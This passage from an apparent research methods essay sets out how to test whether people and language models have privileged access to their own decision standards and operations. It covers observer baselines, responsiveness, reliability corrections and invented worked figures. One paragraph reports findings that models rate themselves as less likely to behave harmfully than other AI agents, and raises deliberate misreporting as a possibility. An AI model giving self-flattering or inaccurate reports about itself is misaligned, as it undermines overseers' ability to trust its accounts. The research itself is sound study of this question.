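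To fit the weights, researchers need to put all the attributes on the same scale. *Self-interpretability* did this by dividing the difference between two options by the attribute's whole range. If flats range from 40 to 120 square metres, a difference of 20 square metres counts as 20/80, or 0.25. The weight for size can then be compared with the weight for rent.

The researchers could get better evidence about operations by hiding the details of each flat and revealing them one at a time, when the agent asks. Someone who decides by a single attribute would look up that attribute for both flats and ignore the rest. But a log of a model's requests shows only which information it asked for, not what the network did with it. To test hidden operations, the researchers would need copies of a model trained to use different methods, and evidence from their activations that the copies use those methods.

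### Three measures for each level

The simplest measure is accuracy, the correlation between what agents report and what the researchers find. The next is the advantage over observers:

advantage = accuracy of the agent's reports − accuracy of an observer's reports about the same agent

A human observer would review a person's choices, as in Morris and colleagues' study, and a different model would review a model's. The observers would need the same examples, choices and questions as the agent. Researchers should use several observers for models, including a near-twin, because a similar model may do as well as the model itself. People have no exact equivalent of a near-twin, so the main comparison for both people and models should use observers who aren't especially similar to the agent.

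A third measure is how far the report changes when the researchers change the state it describes:

responsiveness = change in the report / change in the measured state

Suppose that further examples raise the weight an agent gives to quiet from 0.2 to 0.6, and the weight the agent reports rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The responsiveness is the change in the reported weight divided by the change in the actual weight, 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. An agent who always says that quiet matters most may often be right, but her responsiveness will be zero.

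Binder and colleagues made a similar comparison using a version of GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself. They changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but didn't train it to predict the new behaviour. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%. So its predictions partly followed the change, as they would if the model were simulating itself.

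### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, although the first two match Morris and colleagues' results for homes. Each number is a correlation, so a perfect report would score 1.

| | Self-report | Observer | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, standards | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| People, operations | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Models, standards | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Models, operations | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

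In raw accuracy, people score 0.40 higher on standards than on operations, and models score 0.10 lower. The two profiles therefore differ by 0.40 − (−0.10), or 0.50, which seems to strongly support the suspected contrast. People's advantage over observers is 0.09 larger on standards than on operations, and models' advantage is 0.05 smaller, so on this measure the profiles differ by only 0.14.

Most of the raw difference disappears because the observers show much the same pattern. They describe people's standards 0.31 better than people's operations, and models' standards 0.05 worse than models' operations. Their scores therefore differ by 0.36 without any access to the agents' minds or networks. In this example, people's standards are easier for anyone to describe than their operations. The remaining 0.14 might come from privileged access.

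The 0.14 is also less certain than the 0.50, because it depends on eight measurements instead of four. If each correlation had a standard error of 0.03 and the errors were independent, the standard error would be 0.03 × √4 = 0.06 for the raw difference and 0.03 × √8 = 0.085 for the difference in advantage. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in advantage would run from about −0.03 to 0.31, so the experiment couldn't rule out that the profiles were the same. Researchers would need a much larger study to test for privileged access than to compare accuracy.

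Subtracting one correlation from another is also only one reasonable way to measure the advantage. Another is to calculate how much of the distance to a perfect score it closes. For people, going from 0.63 to 0.80 on standards closes 46% of that distance, while going from 0.32 to 0.40 on operations closes only 12%. For models, the figures are 9% for standards and 20% for operations. The difference between the profiles is again large on this scale, at about 45 percentage points. But if we square the correlations to get the share of variation explained, people's reports explain about 1.6 times as much as observers' reports for both standards and operations, so people's advantage is no greater on standards than on operations. The researchers should therefore choose a scale before they see the results, and be cautious about any conclusion that holds on only one scale.

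### Correcting for unreliable measures

Accuracy can also look low because the measurements are poor. If the researchers estimated the same agent's weights twice, from two sets of choices, the results would differ a little. *Reliability* is the correlation between such repeated measurements. The standard correction estimates what the correlation would have been with perfect measures:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the reports × reliability of the evidence)

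Suppose the reliability for people's standards is 0.90 for reports and 0.95 for the fitted weights. The corrected correlation is 0.80/√(0.90 × 0.95), or 0.87. Choice methods are harder to identify and describe, so suppose the two reliabilities for operations are 0.70 and 0.50. The corrected correlation is 0.40/√(0.70 × 0.50), or 0.68. The gap between people's knowledge of their standards and of their operations shrinks from 0.40 to 0.19. If observers' reports are as reliable as people's own, the gap in advantage falls from 0.09 to 0.05.

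The correction sometimes makes a large difference. Cao and colleagues found reliabilities between 0.911 and 0.986 for the weights of their model judges, so correcting for errors in those weights would hardly change the results. The human ratings in Contreras's questionnaire study were less reliable. Correcting for this left the correlations for four of the five dimensions near zero, but the 0.40 correlation for verbosity was 71% of the highest correlation possible with those ratings. Blandfort and Pawar used simulations to estimate the score that a perfect predictor would get from their noisy data. Models that had seen the exact test questions typically reached only 27% of that score, so measurement noise alone doesn't explain the models' poor self-predictions.

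The formula assumes that errors are random and unrelated. It can't correct the error if researchers assume the wrong choice method, because they may get the same wrong weights every time. A model with its temperature set to zero will also repeat its answer to the same question almost exactly, which makes its reports look perfectly reliable. Researchers should reword the question to check whether the answer stays the same.

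### What could still make the comparison misleading

The levels may not be equally difficult for people and models. Researchers can use observers' scores to help detect this, and could select questions on which observers do equally well at every level. There must also be something distinctive about the agent for it to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour couldn't be predicted from other models. The share was about 4% for differences in which subjects models found hard, and up to 97% for some evaluations of models working as agents. When asked which subjects it finds hard, even a model that knew itself perfectly would have almost no advantage over an outsider.

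Models can reread their work, whereas people have to remember theirs, so researchers could test both groups with and without a record of their choices. To test a model's knowledge of its standards without the record, they can ask it in a new conversation, as Atkinson and colleagues did, because the standards are stored in the network. Operations are harder to test this way, because a model in a new conversation has no memory of how it made a particular choice and can say only what it would normally do. If researchers leave the record in the context window, they must give it to the observer too. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models a record of their own past behaviour, the models' predictions correlated at 0.19 with what they did in other situations, compared with 0.28 for an outside model given the same record.

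People and models may also know the answer but not give it. An agent who wanted the commission might say that she cared about the client. Researchers can pay people for accuracy, but there is no obvious equivalent for a model. Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted less harmful behaviour from themselves than from AI agents in general, by an average of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also tried a method that survey researchers use for embarrassing questions, in which respondents say how many statements on a list are true but not which ones. This method revealed no hidden knowledge where direct questions had failed, though they accept they couldn't fully distinguish ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

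Finally, training could give models an unfair advantage. Binder and colleagues trained their models on 30,000 examples of self-prediction, which is practice no person gets. Before that training, the models did about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. The main comparison should therefore use models that haven't been trained on self-reports, with trained models as a separate group. Blandfort and Pawar found that training on self-reports can also change the behaviour the reports describe, so researchers have to measure that behaviour again after training.

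A model may still have read about similar experiments and learned what a good answer looks like. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* tries to avoid this by having models use what they know about themselves to produce unfamiliar responses, instead of describing themselves. In the letting task, the researchers could ask agents to bet on which of two new flats they would choose for a client, then later offer them the same pair. These bets would test whether an agent can predict its choices, but not whether it can say what guides them, because it could win by simulating the choice.
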